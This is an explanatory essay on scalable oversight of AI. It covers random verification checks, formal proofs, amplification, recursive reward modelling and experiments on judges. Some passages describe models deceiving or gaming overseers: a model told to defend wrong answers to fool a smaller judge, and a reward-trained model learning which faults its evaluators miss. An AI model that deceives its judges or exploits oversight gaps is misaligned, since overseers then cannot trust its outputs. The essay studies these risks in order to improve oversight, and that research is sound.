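# Verification and judgement in the oversight of AI outputs

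## What it means to verify an answer and what it means to judge one

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise a system that knows more or can do more than they can. Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave the usual definition in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), which is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues had defined it as the problem of aligning a model in training with only a limited amount of human oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents both definitions, which describe different problems. An overseer who lacks time could check any one answer but has to choose which, while one who lacks knowledge may study a single answer at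 length and still not know whether it is right.

In January 2026 Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that people could still read and understand what models produced. Much alignment work depended on that, from making training data to reading transcripts. Leike expected that once people no longer understood what a model was doing on many tasks, the work would feel like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Researchers have proposed several protocols for that situation, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI lab using one in production.

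### Accepting an output and training on a verdict

A person or model, here called the judge, still has to decide whether an output passes. The verdict can serve two purposes, and a judge who is good enough for one may not be good enough for the other.

People usually check a finished piece of work to decide whether to accept or reject it. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh describes an executive assistant who drafts itineraries and briefings with AI tools. The assistant has caught enough mistakes that she now sets time aside to check for them, since she is still responsible for the itinerary. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), Feigh explains that such checking has no obvious end because workers "do not know whether an error exists", let alone where it might be. Doctors face the same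 problem with more at stake. The US Federation of State Medical Boards holds the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI, but *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) points to a growing body of research suggesting that physicians often miss errors in AI-generated medical information.

The other purpose is to train a model. Human raters say which of the model's outputs they prefer, and training makes outputs of that kind more likely. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of raters who cannot tell from reading a model's code whether or how it will run, but whose preferences still go into the training signal.

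Wrongly accepting an answer, such as an itinerary or a diagnosis, does harm through that one answer. A wrong verdict in training affects the model's future outputs, although a single random error matters less there because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings. Collecting more ratings, whether from the same judge or from others, does not remove systematic errors, because judges make them in the same direction each time. AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes. A model trained on these ratings can learn a systematic error as if it were part of the task.

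### A schedule with one fault

Suppose an AI model draws up a conference timetable and claims that it contains no conflicts. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use this case to explain when passing a check counts as evidence. The organiser first breaks the claim into requirements: every session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and its room, and no two sessions that share a speaker or a room may overlap. If a speaker called Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, comparing the two entries is enough to show that the timetable breaks the second requirement.

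Say the list has 20 requirements and the schedule breaks exactly one. The organiser picks a requirement at random and compares it with the original records. She hits the broken one with probability 1/20 and misses it with probability 19/20, or 0.95. She then draws again from the full list, independently of what came before. The probability that 60 such draws all miss the fault is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times:

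0.95^60 ≈ 0.046, or about 4.6%.

This calculation doesn't depend on the model's honesty, because the organiser wrote the list before she asked the model anything, the requirement is drawn at random, and the records are fixed. Even if the model had located the clash and produced an answer designed to hide it, the detection rate would still be at least 1/20 per draw. If the organiser used the model's explanations to choose where to look, that minimum would no longer be guaranteed. Verification is a check with a known limit on the chance that a wrong answer passes, whoever produced the answer and however they chose it.

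With only 20 requirements, she would do better to go through the whole list once, which would show whether the answer meets them all if she makes no mistakes. Random checks are worthwhile when a single check can expose a fault anywhere in the answer. For example, Freivalds' check tests whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. Each run catches a wrong product with probability at least one half, so the chance that five runs all miss it is at most 1 in 32.

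The 4.6% is the chance that a schedule with one fault passes the review. The chance that a schedule which passed has a fault also depends on how often the model produces faulty schedules. If half its schedules contain one fault and the rest none, about 4.4% of those that pass will be faulty. If 99% contain one fault and the rest none, about 82% of those that pass will be faulty.

Computer scientists call such a procedure sound if it rarely accepts a false claim, and complete if it usually accepts a true one that somebody defends honestly. A ticket gate at a railway station is sound if it seldom opens for forged tickets, and complete if it usually opens for valid ones inserted correctly. Either property is easy to achieve without the other, since a gate welded shut lets no forgery through but also blocks every valid ticket. Zhang and colleagues work out a version of the conference review with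 this defect. The organiser has 100 requirements, time for only 20 checks and a demanding standard of evidence, and so rejects every schedule, good or bad.

Human slips pull the two properties apart as well. If the organiser misreads a good entry as a clash once in a hundred checks, and rejects at the first failure, a faultless schedule gets through 60 checks only about 55% of the time. (Zhang and colleagues prove bounds on both kinds of mistake when the human checker is fallible.)

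Passing 60 checks, or 600, also gives no assurance about the next schedule. Suppose the organiser sends back each faulty schedule she catches, and the model returns another with a single new fault. Over 20 such rounds, the chance that she accepts a faulty schedule is about 61%, even though each review has less than a one in twenty chance of missing the fault. For this reason, the guarantees of Zhang and colleagues cover only one review of one fixed claim, not repeated cycles of revision. Training a model on verdicts involves very many such cycles.

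A schedule with no conflicts may still be a bad one. It may put the two most popular talks at the same hour, or leave newcomers with nothing to attend after lunch. There is no list of requirements for a good schedule to sample at random, so nobody can calculate the chance that a bad one is accepted. People judge schedules anyway, and an organiser who has run twenty conferences probably judges them well. Judgement is a verdict whose reliability depends on the judge, without a bound of the kind above.

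A good track record does not turn judgement into verification, because it averages over past cases and the next case may be of a different kind. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one AI model defended an answer while a smaller one questioned it and decided whether to accept it. On a set of difficult science questions, the smaller model accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones without any revision. On a harder exam, the same pair of models did no better than chance, and the smaller one accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

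Verifying one claim can also make an overseer too confident in another. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even when an overseer verifies the right proposition, the way a model presents truthful evidence may steer the overseer's conclusion. For example, an organiser who has just watched a schedule pass 60 checks for conflicts is likely to think well of the schedule overall.

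### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How far an answer can be verified depends partly on the task. The usual terms for this difference, "crisp" and "fuzzy", come from a November 2024 post by Leike in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines them as two ends of a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or adding up a restaurant bill, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

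A fuzzy task can be easy. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which people do correctly even though hardly anyone could write down the rule. They use the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" for a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Job interviews may be an everyday example, because a confident manner can impress one interviewer after another but be a poor guide to how well someone will do the job. Their own example is the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, so a poll of experts would have given the wrong answer.

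A particular judge may be unable to verify the answer to a crisp task. Code either runs correctly or it does not, but a rater who may only read it has to rely on judgement, as does a reader facing a long, persuasive proof with a false step. Better tools can make verification possible in such cases. Anthropic reports that its model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A program checks each step, so nobody needs to trust Claude's reasoning, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. The judge's expertise also matters. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some fuzzy tasks are easy for a specialist to supervise and hard for everybody else.

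### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about overseeing AI often treat three questions as one: whether there is a right answer, whether some method would find it, and whether anyone can be sure the method has found it.

The question of how many people crossed London Bridge on a given day in 1700 has a right answer, but almost certainly no method will ever recover it. The question of whether the aether exists also had a right answer in 1880, and physics did reach it, through Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists in 1880 were using a method that would eventually find the truth, but they could not tell that it had not yet done so. Bowkis and colleagues think research on AI alignment may be in a similar state, mostly right or mostly wrong at a given moment with nobody able to tell which, and they base an argument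 about automating that research on this idea.

Much of the writing on oversight assumes that there is a ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the judge's verdict. AISI stipulates that a model's outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory, even if no rater can see it immediately. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that "the ground truth is out there somewhere" although the overseer usually does not get it. He then allows that the tasks he has in mind, such as deciding which of two replies is less offensive, might have no single correct answer, which is in tension with his first remark. If there is no correct answer, a judge cannot be wrong, and the remaining question is whose preferences should count. Zhang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by excluding contested judgements, creative work and matters of preference from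 their guarantees.

People make two bad inferences when they confuse whether an answer can be checked with whether there is a fact of the matter. One is that if nobody can check whether a conference schedule is good, its quality must be a matter of taste, though many attendees missing the talks they came for would suggest otherwise. The other is that if there is a fact of the matter, enough effort will reveal it.

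It is harder to be certain of a judgement when the judge is weaker than the system under review. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, observes that an overseer can watch such a system perfectly and still not learn whether it is right. The overseer then has to construct a signal of correctness from weaker evidence. The survey warns that this signal can give high confidence in a wrong answer, a risk that does not arise when there is no signal.

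Writers on the problem have taken four main views. Some hold that an overseer should accept only what somebody can verify. Others would use verdicts on easier questions to reach verdicts on hard ones, either by splitting a hard question into parts and giving people AI help with them, or by having two models argue in front of a judge. A third, less strict view is that judges need only be right often enough for the purpose at hand. The fourth view, which comes from philosophy, is that a verdict can be objectively wrong even if nothing guarantees that anyone will ever find the error.

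## The case for accepting only what can be verified

The strictest view is that an overseer should accept an AI output only after a check with a known limit on how often it misses faults. The argument for this view starts with adversaries, who can exploit gaps in an overseer's judgement. Suppose a customs officer has caught 95% of the forged invoices that crossed her desk. That figure covers only the forgeries people happened to send. A forger who learns which kinds she misses can send only those, and her record then doesn't predict whether she will catch the next one. Random checks of a conference schedule avoid this problem because every faulty schedule has at least a fixed chance of being caught, even one that a model designed to evade the checks.

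Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, take this argument furthest. They point out that people without a guarantee have to act on beliefs and evidence, and that a capable adversary can manipulate both. But no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. They therefore want powerful hardware to run only software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what the software must and must not do. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. They would let AI write the software and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof.

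Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. They reason that a computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find one. But a proof can exist and be far too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. Tegmark and Omohundro would answer that nobody could be confident of that, and they distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good grounds for believing that it is.

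David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). These approaches use a world model, which describes how the AI system's surroundings behave; a safety specification; and a verifier, which guarantees that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. For a delivery robot, the specification might forbid collisions, and the verifier might show that the chance of one is below one in a million per trip. The world model can be crude if it errs towards caution, for instance by assuming that pedestrians can move faster than anyone runs.

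### How a small program checks a long proof

None of this would help much if people had to read the proofs, but a program called a proof assistant can check them. In Lean, a proof assistant that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began in 2013, the user first states a theorem, for example that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice a whole number, so the proof starts with 2a and 2b and has to name a whole number whose double is 2a + 2b. The user supplies a + b and cites the rule of arithmetic that 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b). A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows by one of a fixed set of rules. If the user had supplied a + b + 1, the last step would fit no rule and the kernel would reject the proof.

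Longer proofs contain more steps of the same kind. Any tool that helps find the steps, including an AI model, stays outside the kernel, so its mistakes can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best applications for language models because the checker rejects anything they make up. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for another system, Metamath, that is only 300 lines long, which a programmer could read in an afternoon. A wrong proof can get through only if the checker or the computer running it is faulty.

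Mathematicians wanted this kind of assurance well before AI could write proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, but their proof relied on computer calculation. In 2005 Georges Gonthier produced a version for the proof assistant Rocq that was about 60,000 lines long, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Even an excellent judge can be unsure of a proof. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist, challenged others to formalise a theorem whose proof had obsessed him for much of the previous year. He admitted to "some small lingering doubts" about it, in a passage quoted by the Lean project (2026).

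In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that AI could not yet do all the proving their plan required, but they expected it soon would. In mathematics, their prediction has proved correct. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof by Claude that has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, far more than any referee could read.

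AI has also proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* names three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI-assisted systems helped to solve. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude produced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. More than 175,000 modules of the proof passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers, according to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). A second verifier is useful because an error in one is unlikely to recur in another that was written separately.

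### What the proofs about 123 software libraries cover

Far more people depend on software than on theorems, and AI now writes much of it. Gavran (2026) observes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that when AI agents write code, programmers do not fully understand it and need some other assurance that it works.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest attempt so far to supply such verification. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that other programs use. The work began from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Fuzz tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs, while the proofs cover every input under 64 MB. The number of such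 inputs has more than 150 million digits.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 compiled test programs finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code as a safeguard). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, about 180 million lines in total. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed while it was constructing the proofs. One was a security hole in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

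The guarantee applies to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. It covers only the parts of a library that those test programs use, and EconoTimes notes that it does not establish that the libraries have no other bugs. It leaves out most logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work. For example, banking software that credits a payment to the wrong customer has a serious bug, even if it never crashes. To rule out such errors, somebody has to write the rules down. A published standard already describes the format used by the compression software zlib. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that Linux's version of zlib conforms to that standard.

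Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, but outsiders can rerun the proofs it published without trusting the company or Claude. However, the proofs are about ordinary programs, not Claude itself. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that powerful systems with proofs would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they considered too messy to verify. Today's leading models are neural networks, so for now the strict view is easier to apply to a model's outputs than to the model itself.

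### When a fallible person does the checking

Many claims have no machine-checkable proof, and people who check them make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues work out how much of the guarantee still holds in such cases. In their procedure, the reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score, one failed check ends the review with a rejection, and she accepts the claim once the score reaches a threshold she set beforehand. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to 5% or less, she sets the threshold at 1/0.05, or 20.

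The value of a pass depends on both the check and the person. A wrong product of two tables of numbers passes Freivalds' check at most half the time. Suppose the reviewer carries out each check correctly at least 90% of the time and, in the worst case, every slip lets the wrong product through. It then passes with probability at most

1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55,

and each pass multiplies the score by 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Five passes bring the score to 19.9, just short of the threshold, so she needs six.

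The guarantee follows from the mathematics of fair bets. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/0.55 with probability at most 0.55 and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the score does not grow on average. A gambler who starts with £1 and takes only bets that are fair or worse has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20, no matter when she stops. Likewise, a false claim has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold during the review, even if the model adapts its replies to all the reviewer's earlier questions.

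A true claim also has to pass every check, and the model has to supply adequate evidence each time. If it always does, the reviewer in this example has a guaranteed chance of only 0.9^6, or about 53%, of accepting a correct product. A seventh check would cut the limit on false acceptance from 2.8% to 1.5%, but it would also lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product to 48%. Making each check more reliable helps more than adding checks. At 99% reliability per check, five checks are enough, and a correct product is accepted at least 95% of the time.

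For some claims, no length of review works. A reviewer who is 90% reliable needs 332 passed checks to accept a schedule with 100 requirements, and even a faultless schedule would almost never pass that many. She can also follow up suspicious entries and keep the guarantee if each check has a fixed probability of being random, but if that probability is one in five, she needs 1,663 passes.

Zhang and colleagues compare one full check with several smaller ones on a claimed product of two 20-by-20 tables. Multiplying the tables out is an exact test, but they assume that a person completes it without a slip only 93.8% of the time. The chance of accepting a wrong product could therefore be as high as 6.2%, which misses a 5% target. Five Freivalds checks with the same total effort lower that limit to 3.3%, because a wrong product has to pass all five. The five checks accept a correct product at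 least 91.1% of the time.

Small checks have this advantage only if each is easy enough to make up for the reviewer spending less effort on it and having more chances to reject a true claim. The reliability figures are assumed, and nobody has yet measured them on human reviewers. If the full multiplication is half as mentally demanding as Zhang and colleagues first assume, it also meets both targets.

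Their simulations involve judgement rather than verification, because the judging model could accept an answer on any grounds, with no prescribed checks or threshold. The table gives the shares of right and of wrong first answers that each judge accepted without revision, on 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 from the harder Humanity's Last Exam.

| Exam | Answering model | Judging model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
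|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% |

On the harder exam, even the better pair accepted more than a third of the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers deliberately. Haiku accepted 6% of them. It accepted 9% when Sonnet was told that its judge was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be due to chance. These rates cover only two ways of deceiving one judge, and another way might work much better.

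### Who checks the specification

The main objection to the strict view is that a valid proof can still prove the wrong thing. For example, a timetable can be proved free of conflicts just because it is empty. Someone has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people meant, and a proof assistant cannot do that.

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties that somebody has proved. With older projects, such as the compiler CompCert, readers could assume that the proved properties were worth proving, because researchers had staked their reputations on them and others had reviewed the work at length. Those projects still had bugs. By his rough guess, AI has increased the volume of such software a thousandfold, far more than the same kind of review can handle.

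In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models, though their employer sells help with those choices. A proof may also concern a simplified model of a program instead of the program itself. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about how a blockchain checks account balances. The proof initially covered only a model of those checks, and the engineers later proved that the actual code was equivalent to the model. The exercise was still useful because it exposed a design flaw before anyone had written the code.

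Defenders reply that a specification is smaller and more stable than the output it governs. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state in Lean and 13 million lines to prove. Many people can examine the statement and the definitions behind it before a model starts work, and the statement stays the same whichever model writes the proof. People can also reduce how much they have to trust besides the specification. Keles praises the library proofs for being about compiled programs, because errors in the compiler then don't matter. He still calls what must be trusted "huge", since it includes a description of how the processor and Linux behave.

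The reply is convincing for mathematics, fairly good for software that has a written standard, and much weaker for systems that act in the world. A rule against making dangerous DNA needs a definition of "dangerous", and any proof that a sequence is harmless depends on a model of what it does in the body. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof of safety could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. A limit on the probability of harm, as in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, allows for uncertainty, but it holds only if the world model is adequate. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave the specification to people and have an AI help check that nothing is missing. But if people cannot assess the AI's suggestions, they face the original problem again, which a proof will not solve.

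Many tasks have no formal specification. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, and no formula exists for the seat. An overseer who accepts only verifiable outputs must reject good interfaces along with bad ones, as well as most medical advice and nearly every research plan. Tegmark and Omohundro think safety justifies considerable inconvenience and expense, and would apply the rule first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories. In those settings, refusing a harmless request does far less harm than granting a catastrophic one. In a hospital, refusing sound advice can also lead to a death, so the case for the strict rule is much weaker there.

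## Building hard judgements out of easier ones: amplification and recursive reward modelling

An overseer can split a question that nobody can judge into smaller questions that people can judge, and build the verdict from the answers. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives a simple example. Someone wants to know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and the AI system she is using doesn't know. She asks it how much of each will dissolve in a litre. It answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so she concludes that sugar dissolves better. Together they have answered a question that the system couldn't answer alone, although the result depends on the accuracy of the two figures.

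### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) built a training method on this idea. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with copies of the improved model.

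One task in their experiments was a mathematical version of this puzzle. A machine shuffles 64 cards the same way every time, and the question is where the card in position 5 will be after 32 shuffles. Anyone with a chart of what one shuffle does can work out two shuffles by using the chart twice. The untrained model's answers are useless, but it soon learns to imitate the person's answers for two shuffles. To work out four, the person asks the model where the card will be after two shuffles, and then where a card starting from that position will be after two more. Once the model can answer for four shuffles directly, the person can use it to answer for eight, then 16, then 32, without ever having to do anything harder than ask two questions in a row.

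The model learned this and four other tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network, almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question and combine the replies, because a second model learned to imitate those steps.

However, a short program split the questions in these experiments, using rules that lead to the right answer. The results show that the training loop works when someone already knows a good way to split the question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can split real problems.

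Their example of a real problem is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost divides into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person then has to decide how much extra money a more punctual service is worth. The model is supposed to learn such value judgements from the way the person combines the answers, without a separate written account of what makes a design good.

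The method assumes that questions can be broken into smaller ones, so that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy. The improvement can be small and the process very inefficient, because the model can still learn from a team that does only 10% better. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which copies of a model should not have.

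After training, the model answers in a single step and may use a method very different from the one the person used to split the question. A city council that wanted to know why the model chose one design could not look up the smaller verdicts that led to the answer.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that people can often assess work they could not have produced, as restaurant critics do. In ordinary reward modelling, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings of another model's outputs, and that other model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. In recursive reward modelling, models trained this way help people rate the outputs of the next model, which does a harder task.

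"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" uses the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. To rate one attempt, a person would have to read several hundred pages, and training requires many ratings. The developers therefore start by training an assistant to summarise plots, using ratings from people, who can compare a chapter with its summary in a few minutes. Other assistants learn to follow the characters' development or check the grammar.

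At the next level, the developers train the novelist. The person now uses the assistants' reports to rate each novel. Suppose a wizard dies in chapter 3 and is alive again in chapter 20, with no explanation. If the plot summary includes both events, the person gives the novel a low rating, and the novelist learns to avoid such mistakes. If the summary leaves out the death, the person gives the flawed novel a high rating, and the novelist may learn that dead characters can come back without explanation.

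The method assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues accept that this fails for some tasks, including yes-or-no questions, because checking a bare "yes" means answering the question oneself. They think asking for an explanation as well usually solves the problem.

The person also has to divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the plot is taken from another book, nothing in training discourages the novelist from copying. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model list the things to assess and another look for omissions. That helps only if the second model can recognise an omission and the person can tell whether its objections are sensible.

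Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification, but the two methods train a model differently. In the version of amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, the model learns to copy answers that a person and some helpers put together. In recursive reward modelling, the model learns to produce whatever earns a high rating. It may therefore write a better novel than anyone involved could have written, but it may also learn which faults the evaluator's assistants miss.

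### How errors grow and what voting can repair

Both methods assume that small errors do not build up into large ones. In the card-shuffling task, Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting the questions needed, because one right answer depended on several right answers from the level below. The model was also always a little less accurate than the combined system it was copying.

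Small losses matter in a large tree of questions. Suppose a person splits a question in two, helpers split each half in two, and so on for ten levels. There are then 1,024 small questions at the bottom. If each verdict is right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.999^1024 ≈ 0.36, or about 36%.

People can also make mistakes when they combine the answers, which they have to do 1,023 times. If each combination is also 99.9% reliable, the chance of a tree with no errors is about 13%.

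How much a single error matters depends on the task. If someone slightly misjudges the maintenance costs of one bus route, the better transport design will probably still win. But one wrong position in the card-shuffling task or one false step in a proof usually ruins the result. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one model's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next or whether training can dampen them. They think that if errors can grow only so far, people could argue for trusting each model in the series on the basis of the one before.

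Asking several judges the same question can remove many errors. If three independent judges are each right 99.9% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong about three times in a million. The chance that all 1,024 verdicts are right then rises from 36% to 99.7%. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* describes MAKER, a system in which language models voted on each step of a task and completed over a million steps without an error. A program could verify the answers to those steps, but most hard judgements can't be checked that way.

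Voting does not remove errors that the judges share. Suppose that one error in ten comes from something that misleads every judge, such as a misprint in a reference book they all use. One question in 10,000 then gets a wrong answer however many judges vote, so the chance that all 1,024 verdicts are right cannot rise much above 90%. Voting lowers the chance of a right answer on a question that misleads most judges. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time.

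To settle a question by vote, judges also need answers that can match. Three people can vote on where a card ends up, but three good reports on a transport system will differ in almost every sentence, so somebody has to judge which one to use.

### Whether patient deliberation corrects itself

Besides holding votes, a person with unlimited time and helpers could work out an old conclusion again by another route and look for reasons to doubt it. Christiano suggests that there may be a threshold of competence above which such deliberation could in principle correct all its own errors. Similarly, once a child can read, she can learn almost anything in a library, including that one of its books is wrong, but before then more time there helps her little.

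The threshold matters because amplification could not produce the AI assistants Christiano wanted if it stopped working at some level of difficulty. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the goal as assistants of arbitrary power that only try to help the people they work for.

*Capability amplification* calls such a limit an obstruction and describes an artificial case where one certainly exists. In it, a person knows a "yes" or "no" for every possible string of 0s and 1s, with no pattern to the answers. Other people have one day to read her a string, at one digit per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they can never learn her answer for a string of 100,000 digits. A million copies of her would not help, because her answers for shorter strings reveal nothing about her answers for longer ones.

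A more realistic case is a textbook on general relativity written by people who have never studied calculus and who each work for a single day. Probably none of them could understand relativity in that day. The understanding would have to be spread across a huge number of people, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano calls this a hard problem and offers no solution.

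Nobody has shown that people are above the threshold. If deliberation can correct all its errors, then for every error there must be some question that would expose it, and the people deliberating must eventually ask that question and accept the answer. This assumes that there is a way to correct every error, which is the point in doubt. Physicists who believed in the aether had a way to correct their error, but it required an experiment that somebody had to think of and carry out, and rereading the arguments of 1880 might never have been enough.

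Christiano also notes that, under simple assumptions, repeated amplification reaches a fixed point, where another round changes nothing. Both a correct answer and a mistake that everyone involved shares would survive further rounds. Even if people are above the threshold, an overseer cannot conclude that a verdict is free of errors just because it is stable.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

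Experiments can help show whether people can combine small judgements into a sound verdict. Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested this with arguments about film reviews, using no machine learning. According to Evans, one of the researchers, the aim was to learn whether amplification, debate and related approaches could work.

An expert read a Roger Ebert review and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false. The expert then wrote an argument for the claim, with several subclaims, each supported by quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that counted against each step.

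The judges had not read the review, and each estimate covered a single step. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four judges assessed each step, and the procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 of them true and 25 false, using 2,722 estimates. Judges who saw only the main claim gave a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims, so they could not have guessed the answers from general knowledge. When judges saw the arguments, the best rule for accepting claims accepted 10 of the true ones and only one of the false ones. It gave the right verdict on 69% of claims, compared with 51% for rejecting everything.

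However, Ought found that rule after seeing the data, and other rules did worse. A rule specifies which of the judges' estimates counts for each step and how high that estimate must be for the step to pass. The table shows the effect of changing these settings.

| Estimate that counts for each step | Pass mark | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Share of verdicts correct |
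|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (close to the lowest) | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert thought the claim was false. The best rules were therefore those that relied on the most doubtful judge. An overseer who didn't already know the right answers would have had no good way to choose between the rules.

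Some errors arose because judges saw only part of the evidence. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Other parts of the review made this clear, for example by mentioning that one character was a college graduate. The expert arguing against the claim could quote only 200 characters, too few to include the scattered clues. When Ought examined nine false claims that had passed, it found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

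Splitting also made true claims harder to support. For example, a review may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. Someone who reads both paragraphs can tell that the film is avant-garde, but no short quotation shows it.

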